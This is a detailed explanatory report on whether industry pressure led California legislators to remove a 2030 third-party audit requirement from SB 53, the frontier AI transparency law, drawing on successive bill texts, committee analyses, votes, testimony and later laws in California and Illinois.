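# The claim that third-party audits were stripped from California's SB 53

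## What the claim says and the bill it concerns

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a state law about the safety practices of companies that build the most advanced AI models. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but it does not require them to hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it. For part of the summer of 2025, the bill included an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. A common account holds that pressure from the AI industry led to its removal.

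### The claim and its parts

The claim began to circulate before the bill passed. In early September 2025, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published by the AI policy news site Transformer, reported that the audit provision had been "nixed entirely" the week before. The day after Newsom signed the law, the San Francisco Public Press article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* described a "major last-minute deletion" that removed third-party auditing. The same newsroom was using stronger wording by 29 December, when *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* said that the signed version "stripped mention of third-party auditing".

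Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, made a simpler version of the claim. They wrote in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that an earlier version of the bill would have required audits for some AI systems and that the provision was gone before final passage. They did not say why.

The claim in its usual form has three parts:

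1. A draft of SB 53 required large developers to undergo third-party audits.
2. Legislators took the requirement out before the bill passed.
3. They did so because of industry pressure.

Anyone can check the first two parts of the claim by comparing the printed versions of the bill. The cause is harder to establish, and the press accounts are less direct about it than they first appear. Transformer mentioned the deletion in an article about industry lobbying but didn't say that a company had asked for it. The December article in the San Francisco Public Press describes Wiener bargaining with industry, but the amendments in that passage concern whistleblowers, not audits.

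Stronger versions of the claim also circulate. An Assembly committee added the audits in July 2025, after the Senate had passed the bill 37–0, but one version says the bill had them from the start, which is how Transformer's statement that it "initially" relied on them reads. The signed law still mentions third parties in two places, but another version says the late amendments removed every outside check on the companies. The phrase "stripped mention of third-party auditing" suggests this. Whether the remaining mentions count as a check depends on what the law requires of those third parties.

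### Audits, evaluations and disclosures

The third-party audits at issue in SB 53 would have been checks by an outside body on whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, the published document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A third-party evaluation is outside testing of the AI model itself, for example to see whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. A duty to disclose can require a company to tell the public about its use of outside evaluators without requiring it to use any.

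A restaurant practices disclosure when it posts its food-safety plan on the door, with a note saying whether a laboratory has tested its food. The laboratory that tests the chicken for salmonella is doing an evaluation. An auditor reads the fridge temperature logs and checks whether the cooks follow the posted plan. The chicken can pass the laboratory's test even if nobody has filled in the logs for a month. A kitchen can also follow a bad plan exactly, and an auditor who checks only for compliance will pass it.

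Under SB 53, an auditor would have held each company to its own promises rather than to a common safety standard. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes the Assembly committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying of the developers, "They will be defining their own safety protocols."

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how audits of leading AI companies should run, lists specialist non-profits, law firms, accountants, security-testing firms and government bodies as possible auditors. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and client, and limits on selling other services to the client. Independence is hard to achieve in this field because there are few experts and many of them hold shares in the companies they would audit.

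Some people use the word "audit" more broadly. A later California bill, SB 813 of 2026, defined a "covered audit" to include both a check on compliance with state law and an assessment against an "advanced safety standard", according to a July 2026 staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), the Privacy Committee for short. The second kind of assessment is closer to an evaluation. The claim about SB 53 is ambiguous in the same way, since a recommendation for "third-party assessment" is not necessarily a recommendation for compliance audits.

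### SB 1047, the veto and the Working Group

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. His first, SB 1047 of 2024, would have imposed much heavier duties. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down, and assess its risks and put reasonable safeguards in place before release. The bill would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field. According to Singer and Phillips-Robins, critics objected most to new liability for harms, the shutdown rule and a requirement that cloud computing firms identify their customers.

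SB 1047 also had an audit clause. The Privacy Committee's analysis of 16 July 2025 describes the risk assessments and safeguards in that earlier bill as subject to third-party auditing. The start date was negotiated as the bill moved through the legislature, and amendments that the Privacy Committee proposed in 2024 put the first audits in 2028. Those audits would have tested companies against duties imposed by the state, while the later clause in SB 53 would have tested them against a document they wrote themselves. The older clause may also explain some of the confusion about SB 53 having audits "from the start", since Wiener's effort to regulate frontier AI did include audits early on, but in SB 1047.

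Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition. In his veto message he accepted the need for safety protocols and enforceable consequences, but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of experts, to supply that evidence. Its members included Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025, and Wiener presented the expanded SB 53 as a way to put its recommendations into law.

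The report's slogan was "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an approach in which companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies get powers to verify what the companies say. An annual audit would have been one way to verify this. Transformer argued that without it, catching a company that broke its own protocol would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers.

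### What the signed law requires

The main duties in SB 53 fall on large developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety protocol (the law calls it a "frontier AI framework"), comply with it, review it at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days. With every new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, through certain dangerous uses or behaviours, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are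 in imminent danger. The law protects employees in safety roles who report serious dangers, and the Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Two of these duties require developers to disclose their use of third parties. The safety protocol must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) lists this among the protocol's required contents. The report on each new model must also state how far third-party evaluators were involved, though a company could apparently comply by reporting that none were. The claim is therefore wrong if it means that all provisions for outside scrutiny were removed, but those that remain are much weaker than an audit requirement.

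Like SB 53, California's SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on biased AI in health care, had audit clauses in earlier versions that were later removed. SB 243 became law without its clause, and as of July 2026 the Privacy Committee's staff could find no AI audit requirement that California had enacted. Two months later Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes them as creating a framework for verification organisations and a state registry of auditors. The legislators who wrote the bills had described the safety standards under SB 813 as voluntary. Illinois went further in July 2026, requiring annual independent audits of major frontier developers.

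### How a California bill changes on its way

SB 53 changed at most stages between introduction and signature. In a release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener, the bill's author, announced amendments that turned it into a disclosure bill for the largest AI companies. The policy-tracking firm MultiState described the expanded bill in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. At that point, the bill called for published results of third-party evaluations but did not yet require audits, and Wiener was stressing that it created no liability for harms.

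A bill next goes to policy committees, whose members specialise in a subject and can approve the bill on condition that its text changes. Before each hearing, committee staff write an analysis of the bill's contents, the proposed amendments and the positions of supporters and opponents. The Privacy Committee heard SB 53 on 16 July 2025 and added the audit requirement, but the same amendments exempted companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare smaller startups.

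Bills that would cost the state money then go to the Appropriations Committee, which places many of them in the suspense file. Twice a year, the committee decides in private which of these bills advance and which fail, and it can amend those it advances. SB 53 was in the file with about 260 other bills, by the San Francisco Public Press's count, and the committee advanced an amended version on 29 August. According to Transformer, the audits were removed at this stage.

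After that, the full chamber can amend a bill before its final vote. Legislators made dozens more changes to SB 53 on 5 September. A bill that has changed this much since its hearing can go back to the committee that heard it, and the Privacy Committee took up SB 53 again on 11 September. The staff analysis for that hearing listed the removal of the audits first among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". The staff also cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the new text had gone into print only late the previous week.

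LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a public log of the bill's progress, records a 12–1 committee vote on 11 September and a 59–7 vote in the full Assembly on 12 September (the San Francisco Public Press gives 57–7). The Senate then had to vote again because the text had changed greatly since it approved the bill earlier in the year. It agreed to the Assembly's version 29–8 on 13 September.

The public can follow all of these steps through the bill's successive texts and recorded votes. But the Legislature does not publish online records of who changes a bill, as the San Francisco Public Press found when it tried to learn who had drafted the late amendments to SB 53.

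## What the successive texts of the bill show

Only one version of SB 53 required audits. It was the bill's official text from 17 July to 2 September 2025, and neither the full Assembly nor the full Senate voted on it. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists ten printed versions. The table groups them and gives the main votes from LegiScan.

| Text | Audit requirement | Main votes on it |
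|---|---|---|
| 7 January, as introduced | No sign of one | None |
| 27 February, 27 March and 23 May, amended in the Senate | No | Senate, 37–0 |
| 8 July | No | Privacy Committee, 9–0 or 10–0, to pass it with audits added |
| 17 July | Yes, from 2030 | Appropriations Committee, 11–1, to pass it with further amendments |
| 2 September | No | None |
| 5 September | No | Privacy Committee, 12–1; Assembly, 59–7; Senate, 29–8 |
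| 17 September (final copy for the governor) and 29 September (signed) | No | None |

### From January to the July hearing

For its first six months, SB 53 dealt with matters other than audits. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the early March text as *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025). CalCompute is a planned public computing cluster for AI research. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described the same two subjects in its summary of the bill for an April hearing. Nothing in the later staff analyses suggests that the January text had an audit clause either.

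The bill that the Senate passed 37–0 on 28 May did not require a safety protocol, so an auditor would have had nothing to check, and the vote was not a vote for audits. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), the Assembly later added the duties to publish safety frameworks, issue transparency reports and report incidents.

The rewrite of 8 July added the protocols but still did not include audits. In the analysis for the 16 July hearing, staff at the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described auditing as a key element of the policy report that was "not yet addressed in this bill". They called the lack of an audit requirement arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a similar New York bill that required independent audits at the time. Wiener agreed to add audits and make several other amendments.

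The committee approved the amended bill that day. LegiScan gives the vote as 10–0 in one place and 9–0 in another, and Bloomberg Law reported 9–0. Those nine or ten Assembly members are the only legislators recorded as voting to add the requirement to the bill.

### How the audit would have worked

The July analysis reproduces the proposed clause, section 22757.16, in full. It would have worked like this:

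1. From 1 January 2030, and at least once a year after that, each large developer would hire an independent third-party auditor to write a report.
2. The auditor would assess whether the developer had "substantially complied" with its own safety protocol, and would list any substantial failures during the previous year.
3. The auditor would also list any parts of the protocol too unclear for anyone to judge whether the developer had complied.
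4. The developer would give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the act, plus any other material reasonably necessary for the assessment.
5. The audit team would include at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and at least one with technical expertise in the safety of AI models.
6. Within 30 days of finishing, the auditor would send the Attorney General a high-level summary that fairly presented the outcome.
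7. The developer would keep the full report for five years.

An auditor who broke these rules, for example by knowingly leaving a material fact out of the summary, would face a civil penalty of up to $10,000. Under the same draft, a developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first knowing violation that created a material risk of death or catastrophe, and up to $10 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General could sue in either case.

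The draft did not define "independent" or "substantially". The developer would choose the auditor, and the clause did not require a licence or a common auditing standard.

Little of what the auditor found would have reached the public. Only the summary would have gone to the state, and the draft exempted it from California's public records law. The Attorney General could have shared the summaries with the governor, the Legislature, state agencies or the federal government, and would have published an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information from them. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which gave the bill high marks for transparency, counted "audit summaries" among the things developers would have to publish, but the proposed wording doesn't support that reading.

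### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Halyard has a short safety protocol. Before releasing a model, Halyard will test whether the model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and will release it only if it scores below 60%. Every week, security staff will review the access logs for Halyard's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If a model shows signs of deceiving its developers, Halyard will "respond appropriately".

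In early 2031 an auditor reviews Halyard's records for 2030. Halyard released four models that year, and testers finished their work on one of them 17 days after its release. The auditor would report this, very probably as substantial noncompliance. Staff also skipped the log review in two weeks out of 52, which a reasonable auditor might let pass, since Halyard did 96% of the reviews it promised. The auditor would list the commitment to respond appropriately as unclear, because no one could say whether Halyard had kept it. Without a list of unclear commitments, a company could protect itself from a bad audit by writing a vague protocol.

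But the auditor could not object to the 60% threshold. If one of the models scored 55% and Halyard released it, Halyard would have complied with the protocol, even if most biologists would call a score of 20% alarming. The auditor also wouldn't have to report that the protocol contained no test for cyberattacks. That omission might break other parts of the act, but the clause required auditors to assess only compliance with the protocol and the protocol's clarity. The committee's staff seem to have hoped for more. They wrote that the public had an interest in auditors who could evaluate "whether appropriate methodologies are being used" against catastrophic risks, but the clause they printed didn't require auditors to do so.

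The audit would also have come late. If Halyard released the untested model in June 2030, the Attorney General might not hear of it until the following spring, unless an employee spoke up first. Such an audit would have been useful mainly for deterring the next violation and giving the state independent evidence.

### When the requirement was removed

Published accounts suggest two dates for the removal of the audit requirement. Transformer's account points to the Appropriations Committee's decision of 29 August, while the San Francisco Public Press describes a last-minute change, which suggests the larger rewrite of 5 September. The evidence favours 29 August.

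The audit requirement was still in the bill in late August. Stanford Law School's scoring, dated 26 August, credits SB 53 with mandating independent third-party audits, and LegiScan records no amendments between 17 July and 2 September. The Appropriations Committee voted on 29 August to pass the bill "as amended", and the Assembly amended the text on 2 September.

Staff then wrote a floor analysis, a summary for members about to vote, of the 2 September version (California Legislature, 2025). It reuses a paragraph from the Privacy Committee's July analysis almost word for word. The July paragraph listed six additions to the bill, the sixth being annual third-party audits. The September paragraph lists the first five in the same order, with the revenue threshold updated from $100 million to $500 million, but omits the audits. The floor analysis does not include audits in its list of major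 provisions either.

An omission from a staff summary is weaker evidence than the bill's wording, and this summary is careless in places. It mentions a duty on operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers, which seems to be left over from SB 1047. But careless copying usually leaves outdated provisions in, so it is hard to see why someone updating the list would have cut its last item, the audits, if the bill still included them.

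The later documents are consistent with this, although they appear to contradict it. The California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis of the 5 September version lists the end of the audit requirement first among 13 "recent amendments". That list must cover both rounds of September amendments, because its second item, the increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million, was already in the analysis of the 2 September text. The Privacy Committee's analysis for the 11 September hearing presents the same 13 items as changes since the committee's own vote in July.

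At that hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said the bill had been "substantially amended on the Assembly floor" since July, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Her description fits either date, because the Assembly made both sets of changes on the floor. Senate staff credited the entire transparency act to "Assembly Amendments of 9/5/25", although its main duties had been in the bill since 8 July. They were comparing the final text with the one the Senate had passed in May, and they gave every change since then the date of the latest version. A reporter working from papers like these could easily date the audits' removal to 5 September too.

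The Appropriations Committee most likely removed the audit requirement on 29 August, with the change taking effect in the text on 2 September, ten days before the Assembly's final vote. This was late in the session but before the 5 September rewrite, so any explanation of the removal has to start with events in August.

### What the law still says about outside assessors

Besides its audit clause, the July draft would have required any company that used outside assessors to disclose a good deal about the arrangement. It did not require companies to have their models tested by outsiders, either before or after 2030. The signed law keeps some of the disclosure requirements.

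| Subject | July draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Use of outside assessors in general | Protocol explains how far, and how, the company will use them | Protocol describes the company's approach to using them |
| Assessments of a particular model | Company publishes the results of any assessment by an outside contractor | Company summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved |
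| Access before release | Company discloses how much time and access assessors had | No requirement |
| Independence | Company discloses whether the assessors were independent | No requirement |
| Restrictions on assessors | Company discloses limits on their work and on what they may tell the public or officials | No requirement |
| Repeatability | Protocol explains how far outsiders could reproduce the company's assessments | No requirement |

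Suppose Halyard hires a testing firm, gives it four days with a new model and forbids it to publish anything. Under the July draft, Halyard would have had to disclose the four-day limit and the publication ban. Under the signed law, it can report that an outside evaluator took part in its risk assessment, which a reader could easily mistake for a thorough independent test.

Outside assessors also lost protection for reporting problems. The July draft's definition of an employee included contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk. A separate clause covered organisations that provided goods or services for assessing or managing that risk. It barred developers from using contracts to stop these organisations or their staff from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. The clause would presumably have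 covered auditors as well as testing firms.

The Privacy Committee's September analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes, which left only employees in safety roles protected. The only route left to outsiders is to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which any member of the public can do. But most categories of incident require that someone has already been hurt or killed, and a company can break its own protocol without causing an incident.

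### The other September changes

Besides the audits, the contractors and the higher revenue threshold, the 13-item list includes these changes:

- Models trained with less than the threshold amount of computing power dropped out of the bill.
- The Attorney General lost the power to change by regulation which developers the bill covers. The Department of Technology will advise the Legislature each year instead.
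- Several definitions became narrower, and the bill gained exemptions, for example for lawful activity of the federal government and for information already available elsewhere in similar form.
- Disclosure requirements became simpler, with a lighter report for frontier developers below the revenue threshold.
- Some kinds of safety incident now count only if they cause actual harm.
- False or misleading statements no longer break the law if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable.
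- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Cities and counties lost the power to regulate frontier models themselves.
- Companies no longer have to publish their assessments of risks from using models internally. They send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services.

Legislators dropped the audits as part of narrowing the whole bill, but a few changes made it broader or stricter. Frontier developers with revenue below $100 million, which the July draft left out, must now publish a basic report on each new model. The July draft's central duty required a large developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. By 2 September the staff summary also included "comply with", and the signed law has the same words. The Legislature made this duty to comply explicit in the same weeks that it dropped the annual audits.

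## What the policy report recommended and whether auditors were ready

Committee staff were partly right when they presented the audit requirement as a recommendation of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report makes a strong case for letting outsiders check what AI companies say about safety, but it does not propose annual compliance audits or any particular law. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues stated at the start that they were arguing neither for nor against any bill.

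### Why disclosure was not enough

The "trust but verify" approach starts with companies disclosing information. Bommasani and colleagues argued that disclosure often fails unless outsiders check it. One of their reasons was that cigarette companies had confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research, then promoted work that made the evidence look uncertain.

Their other reason, which applies even to honest companies, is that a developer can disclose only what it knows, and developers alone do not fully understand the risks of such a new technology. A company could publish everything in its files and still leave out its model's greatest danger because nobody there had thought to look for it.

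Outside evaluators can fill part of that gap. The report distinguishes them from a company's own staff and from contractors the company hires, and names three strengths:

- **Scale.** Thousands of people are willing to test AI models, far more than any company employs or hires for the job.
- **Diversity.** People from other places, professions and backgrounds notice problems that a company's staff miss.
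- **Independence.** Outsiders have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer, so the public has more reason to believe them.

The main obstacle, on this account, is getting permission. Anyone can use most major models, but companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, and researchers who expose flaws risk a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, which would give good-faith testers legal protection like that of cybersecurity testers. Bommasani and colleagues backed the idea and also wanted a system for passing on what testers find, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

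SB 53 never included a safe harbour for independent researchers, even in the July draft. The safe harbour was one of the report's more concrete ideas about third parties, and it got much less attention than the audits did.

### How closely the audit requirement matched

Some passages in the policy report point towards audits. The report lists third-party auditing among the lessons of its historical cases, and suggests that some information too sensitive to publish could go to a government agency or a certified auditor. It also calls for incentives for developers to "follow through on stated safety practices", and the audit in SB 53 would have checked whether they did.

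But Bommasani and colleagues described a more direct model without recommending it. Bills in Illinois and New York would have made companies publish safety protocols and undergo annual third-party audits. They presented these bills as examples of what states were considering, and their own guiding principles include no such duty. An audit mandate also doesn't seem to have been dropped between the March 2025 draft and the final version. Their summary of substantive changes includes a clarification that the safe harbour would protect researchers, not AI companies, and a new suggestion that states could draw on existing technical expertise, but nothing about audits.

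| | Policy report | Audit requirement |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders check | Mainly the risks of AI models, but also companies' safety claims | Whether a company followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear |
| Who does it | A wide range of independent evaluators | One auditor, chosen by the company |
| Ties to the company | None, ideally | A contract with the company, though the auditor must be "independent" |
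| Access | Legal protection for people testing models | Internal records reasonably necessary for the audit |
| Who learns the results | Often the public, with advance notice to companies that need to fix a flaw | The Attorney General, who receives a summary |
| Legal duty | None specified | Every year from 2030 |

An auditor under contract to the company it audits looks more like the report's hired contractors than its independent evaluators. A single audit team would also have had little of the scale or diversity that the report valued, but it would have had access to internal records. An outside researcher might discover that a model gives good advice on making pathogens, but would be unlikely to learn that the developer, like the invented Halyard, had finished its safety tests 17 days after release. A state that took "verify" seriously might well want both audits and outside research.

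The audit requirement was a reasonable way to apply the report, but not the only one, and removing it did not go against a specific recommendation. There is a stronger case that the September bill departed from the report on disclosures about outside testing. Bommasani and colleagues called it "crucial" for the public to know how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them, and what it forbade them to disclose. The July draft would have required most of these disclosures, but the signed law requires none of them.

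### How each side used the report

In July, staff at the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the amendments would "implement the Working Group's recommendations to use third-party assessments" by requiring annual audits. They supported this with long quotations, nearly all about evaluating risks, and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. They also overstated the report's lesson from the energy industry, whose companies had predicted global warming internally while playing it down in public. The staff wrote that the Working Group had noted that earlier "independent audits" could have changed the course of the climate crisis. The passage they had just quoted says only that better third-party assessment could have helped policymakers make more thoughtful decisions.

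In September, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the deleted audit provision more fairly, as one that had "aligned with" the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation. In July the staff had listed the report's subjects as transparency, incident reporting and scoping. They added independent evaluations to that list in September, after the audits had been removed.

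The sponsors had been content without audits. Before the committee added the audit requirement, Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, and its allies wrote a letter about the 8 July text. They acknowledged that the policy report endorsed no legislation, but claimed that SB 53 implemented four of its key recommendations: published safety protocols, published risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In the letter as the Privacy Committee printed it, they didn't complain that third-party verification was missing.

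The bill's findings are just as selective. The report's sixth principle lists "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments of transparency. The matching finding in the July draft repeats this wording but omits third-party evaluations. Another finding copies the report's fifth principle but stops before "as part of a trust-but-verify approach". The committee left both findings unchanged when it added the audits.

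Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill after the audit requirement was removed. In its letter to the Privacy Committee, the company argued that SB 53 implements "trust but verify" through disclosure requirements rather than prescriptive technical mandates. This reading leaves out much of the verification. The law's whistleblower protections provide some, and the policy report says such protections help in checking companies' claims. But the report also says disclosure alone is often insufficient.

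In July and again in September, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade associations quoted the report's warnings against defining the law's scope by company size and against publishing details of security weaknesses. The report does caution against general thresholds based on company size, and SB 53 relies on one. The excerpts from their letters in the two committee analyses do not address the report's argument for third-party assessment.

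### Whether there were enough auditors

The main argument against mandatory audits was that almost nobody was ready to do them. The Working Group (Bommasani and colleagues) received more than 60 submissions on its March draft, and some critics said that third-party evaluations, which they sometimes called audits, were an immature field. They said it lacked agreed standards and a developed science of measurement, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models. The Working Group printed the criticism and said it disagreed with many of the critiques it had received, but did not say which.

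Trade associations made a similar case against AB 1405, the bill to register AI auditors. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026), they called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, face consequences for misconduct, keep business information confidential and follow clear standards. Without any of these safeguards, an audit might reassure the public even if the auditor had checked little.

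In July 2025 the committee's staff answered with the 2030 start date, which gave the market four years to develop. They argued that government should help create useful markets that would not grow without it. A firm has little reason to train AI auditors while nobody has to hire them. The staff also warned against waiting for a catastrophe before requiring accountability.

The objection is weaker against SB 53's audit than it sounds. An auditor can check whether a company ran its promised tests on time without solving the open scientific problem of how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The clause also addressed access by entitling the auditor to the necessary records. Few companies would have needed an audit, since the bill covered only the largest developers.

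The shortage of auditors and professional standards was a problem, though, and a later start date alone would not have solved it, because the clause provided neither standards nor funding. Auditors would have had so few possible clients that losing one might have meant losing much of their income, which would have made it harder for them to stay independent. By 2030, California could have had many firms selling audits but no good way to tell which audits were reliable.

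The opposite complaint was that 2030 was too late. The Privacy Committee's staff cited a projection that some models in 2030 would be trained with 10,000 times as much computing power as models in 2023. If that projection held, audits would begin after the period of fastest change. Companies would also have operated under the law for four years without an audit.

Anthropic's later position supports that complaint. In 2024 the company expected the law to require third-party testing eventually, but thought the right design was not yet clear. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing and auditing of frontier models, and the company proposed requiring developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes both positions. In the same proposal, Anthropic asked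 for published standards, possible licensing and public or pooled funding for evaluators, so it evidently thought the field still needed building, but didn't think companies should wait until that work was finished.

### What later laws suggest

Illinois is the hardest test of the readiness argument. Its legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, and the governor signed it in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. That is two years before California's audits would have begun, and Illinois gave the market much less time to prepare than California would have. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill.

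The Illinois audit is also more demanding than the one in the California draft. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the Illinois bill before it was signed, auditors must assess compliance with the whole act, examine the company's internal controls and explain any material departures from the law. They must also disclose their methods and any conflicts of interest, and a lead auditor must sign the result. State officials can see the reports, and developers must publish high-level summaries, whereas the California draft would have kept even its audit summary out of the public record.

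This shows that legislators and at least two major developers considered annual audits workable by 2028, but not yet that the audits will be good. The first reports will be better evidence of their quality than any prediction. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the trade associations had complained that AI auditing had no adequate standards.

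New York's RAISE Act is much weaker evidence for audits than the July 2025 committee analysis suggested. Privacy Committee staff wrote that the act, which had just passed both houses, included third-party audits, but their footnote links to an earlier print of the bill. When they compared the two bills again in September, SB 53 had lost its own audits. If RAISE had still required them, that should have been at the top of the list of differences, but the staff didn't mention it. Most likely, New York's legislators had also dropped the audits before their final votes, and the July comparison was already out of date. If Morrison Foerster is right that Illinois was the first state to require annual audits of these developers, the signed RAISE Act cannot contain such a requirement.

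SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, began to create the standards and oversight for auditors that the 2025 clause lacked. In the version the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed that July, a new state commission would write minimum standards for checking compliance with the law and advanced standards for safety beyond what the law requires. It would also set procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresented their findings or had conflicts of interest, and criteria for recognising especially capable auditors as "independent verification organizations".

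SB 53's audit clause had set a deadline without setting standards. SB 813 provides for standards, but companies could choose whether to use them. Under the July version, a company would not be liable merely for failing to meet the commission's standards. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had complained that AI auditing lacked standards, still opposed SB 813 unless legislators amended it. It argued that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to oversee standards for so many industries, and that established standards bodies were better suited to do so.

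## What testimony, letters and lobbying accounts show about the cause

Business groups objected to the audit requirement, and legislative staff later attributed its removal to opponents' concerns. That makes industry opposition the best-supported explanation. But the committee that removed the requirement decided privately and never publicly explained why, and the governor's office may have influenced the decision as much as any company did.

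### The reason staff gave

The most direct statement of a cause is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for the 11 September hearing. It introduces the list of changes with the phrase "To address opposition concerns".

All nine organisations registered against the bill were business or trade associations, so "opposition" here can only mean industry. Five opposed it outright: the Business Software Association, the Chamber of Progress, the Consumer Technology Association, the Los Angeles County Business Federation and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The other four opposed it unless amended: the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Insights Association and TechNet.

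The same staff member prepared this analysis and the July one, which argued at length for audits, and probably knew why the clause was removed. But the Appropriations Committee made that change, so this is still a second-hand account of the motive.

The phrase also covers all 13 changes, and it fits some better than others. One change raised the revenue threshold, yet in September CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet were still complaining that the bill had a revenue test at all. Staff were summarising a negotiation rather than explaining each change, so separate evidence is needed to show why the audits were removed.

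### An objection on the record

Ronak Daylami, representing CalChamber, told the Privacy Committee's hearing on 16 July that the organisation was "heavily concerned" about the audit provision, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. She mentioned cost but set it aside. Her main argument was that nobody understood the technology better than the developers, so a "cottage industry" of auditors would not make it safer. She added that New York's RAISE Act, which staff had cited as a comparison, had passed without an audit requirement.

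This is the clearest sign that industry wanted the requirement removed, because a named organisation objected to this clause six weeks before the Appropriations Committee struck it. Wiener acknowledged "a disagreement about audits" at the same hearing and said it had come up in the Judiciary Committee the night before.

Daylami did not name the members who were worried, or offer to drop CalChamber's opposition if the audits were removed. The other opponents were less specific. Robert Boykin of TechNet criticised the bill's scope, disclosure rules and incident reporting without mentioning audits. CCIA's representative endorsed both Daylami's and Boykin's remarks. The Chamber of Progress said only that it loved CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, and opposed the rest.

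Daylami's objection was different from the argument that the auditing industry was not ready. Legislators worried only about a shortage of auditors could have moved the start date beyond 2030 or asked a state agency to study the market. Her objection would have been just as strong in 2030, and only removing the clause would have met it. The removal therefore counts a little against readiness as the main reason, though some legislators may have had both doubts. They may also have found her argument convincing rather than given in to pressure.

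### What the letters asked for

None of the printed letters clearly dates from the weeks when the bill contained the audit requirement, which limits their usefulness. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), includes a long letter from CalChamber and other trade associations about the 8 July text, which had no audit clause. This is almost certainly the letter that the associations later called "our July 12th letter", which would mean they sent it four days before the committee added the audit requirement.

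The associations' September letter responds to the 5 September text, which had no audit clause either. The letter as printed doesn't mention audits, but a lobby group has little reason to keep asking for something it already has. The associations did thank Wiener for improvements "over the last several weeks".

The Chamber of Progress's letter was already out of date in July. The group attacked a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, but the 8 July text defined large developers by the amount of computation they used. Staff still reprinted the letter in the floor analysis of the 2 September text, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). They listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as an opponent but printed no letter from it.

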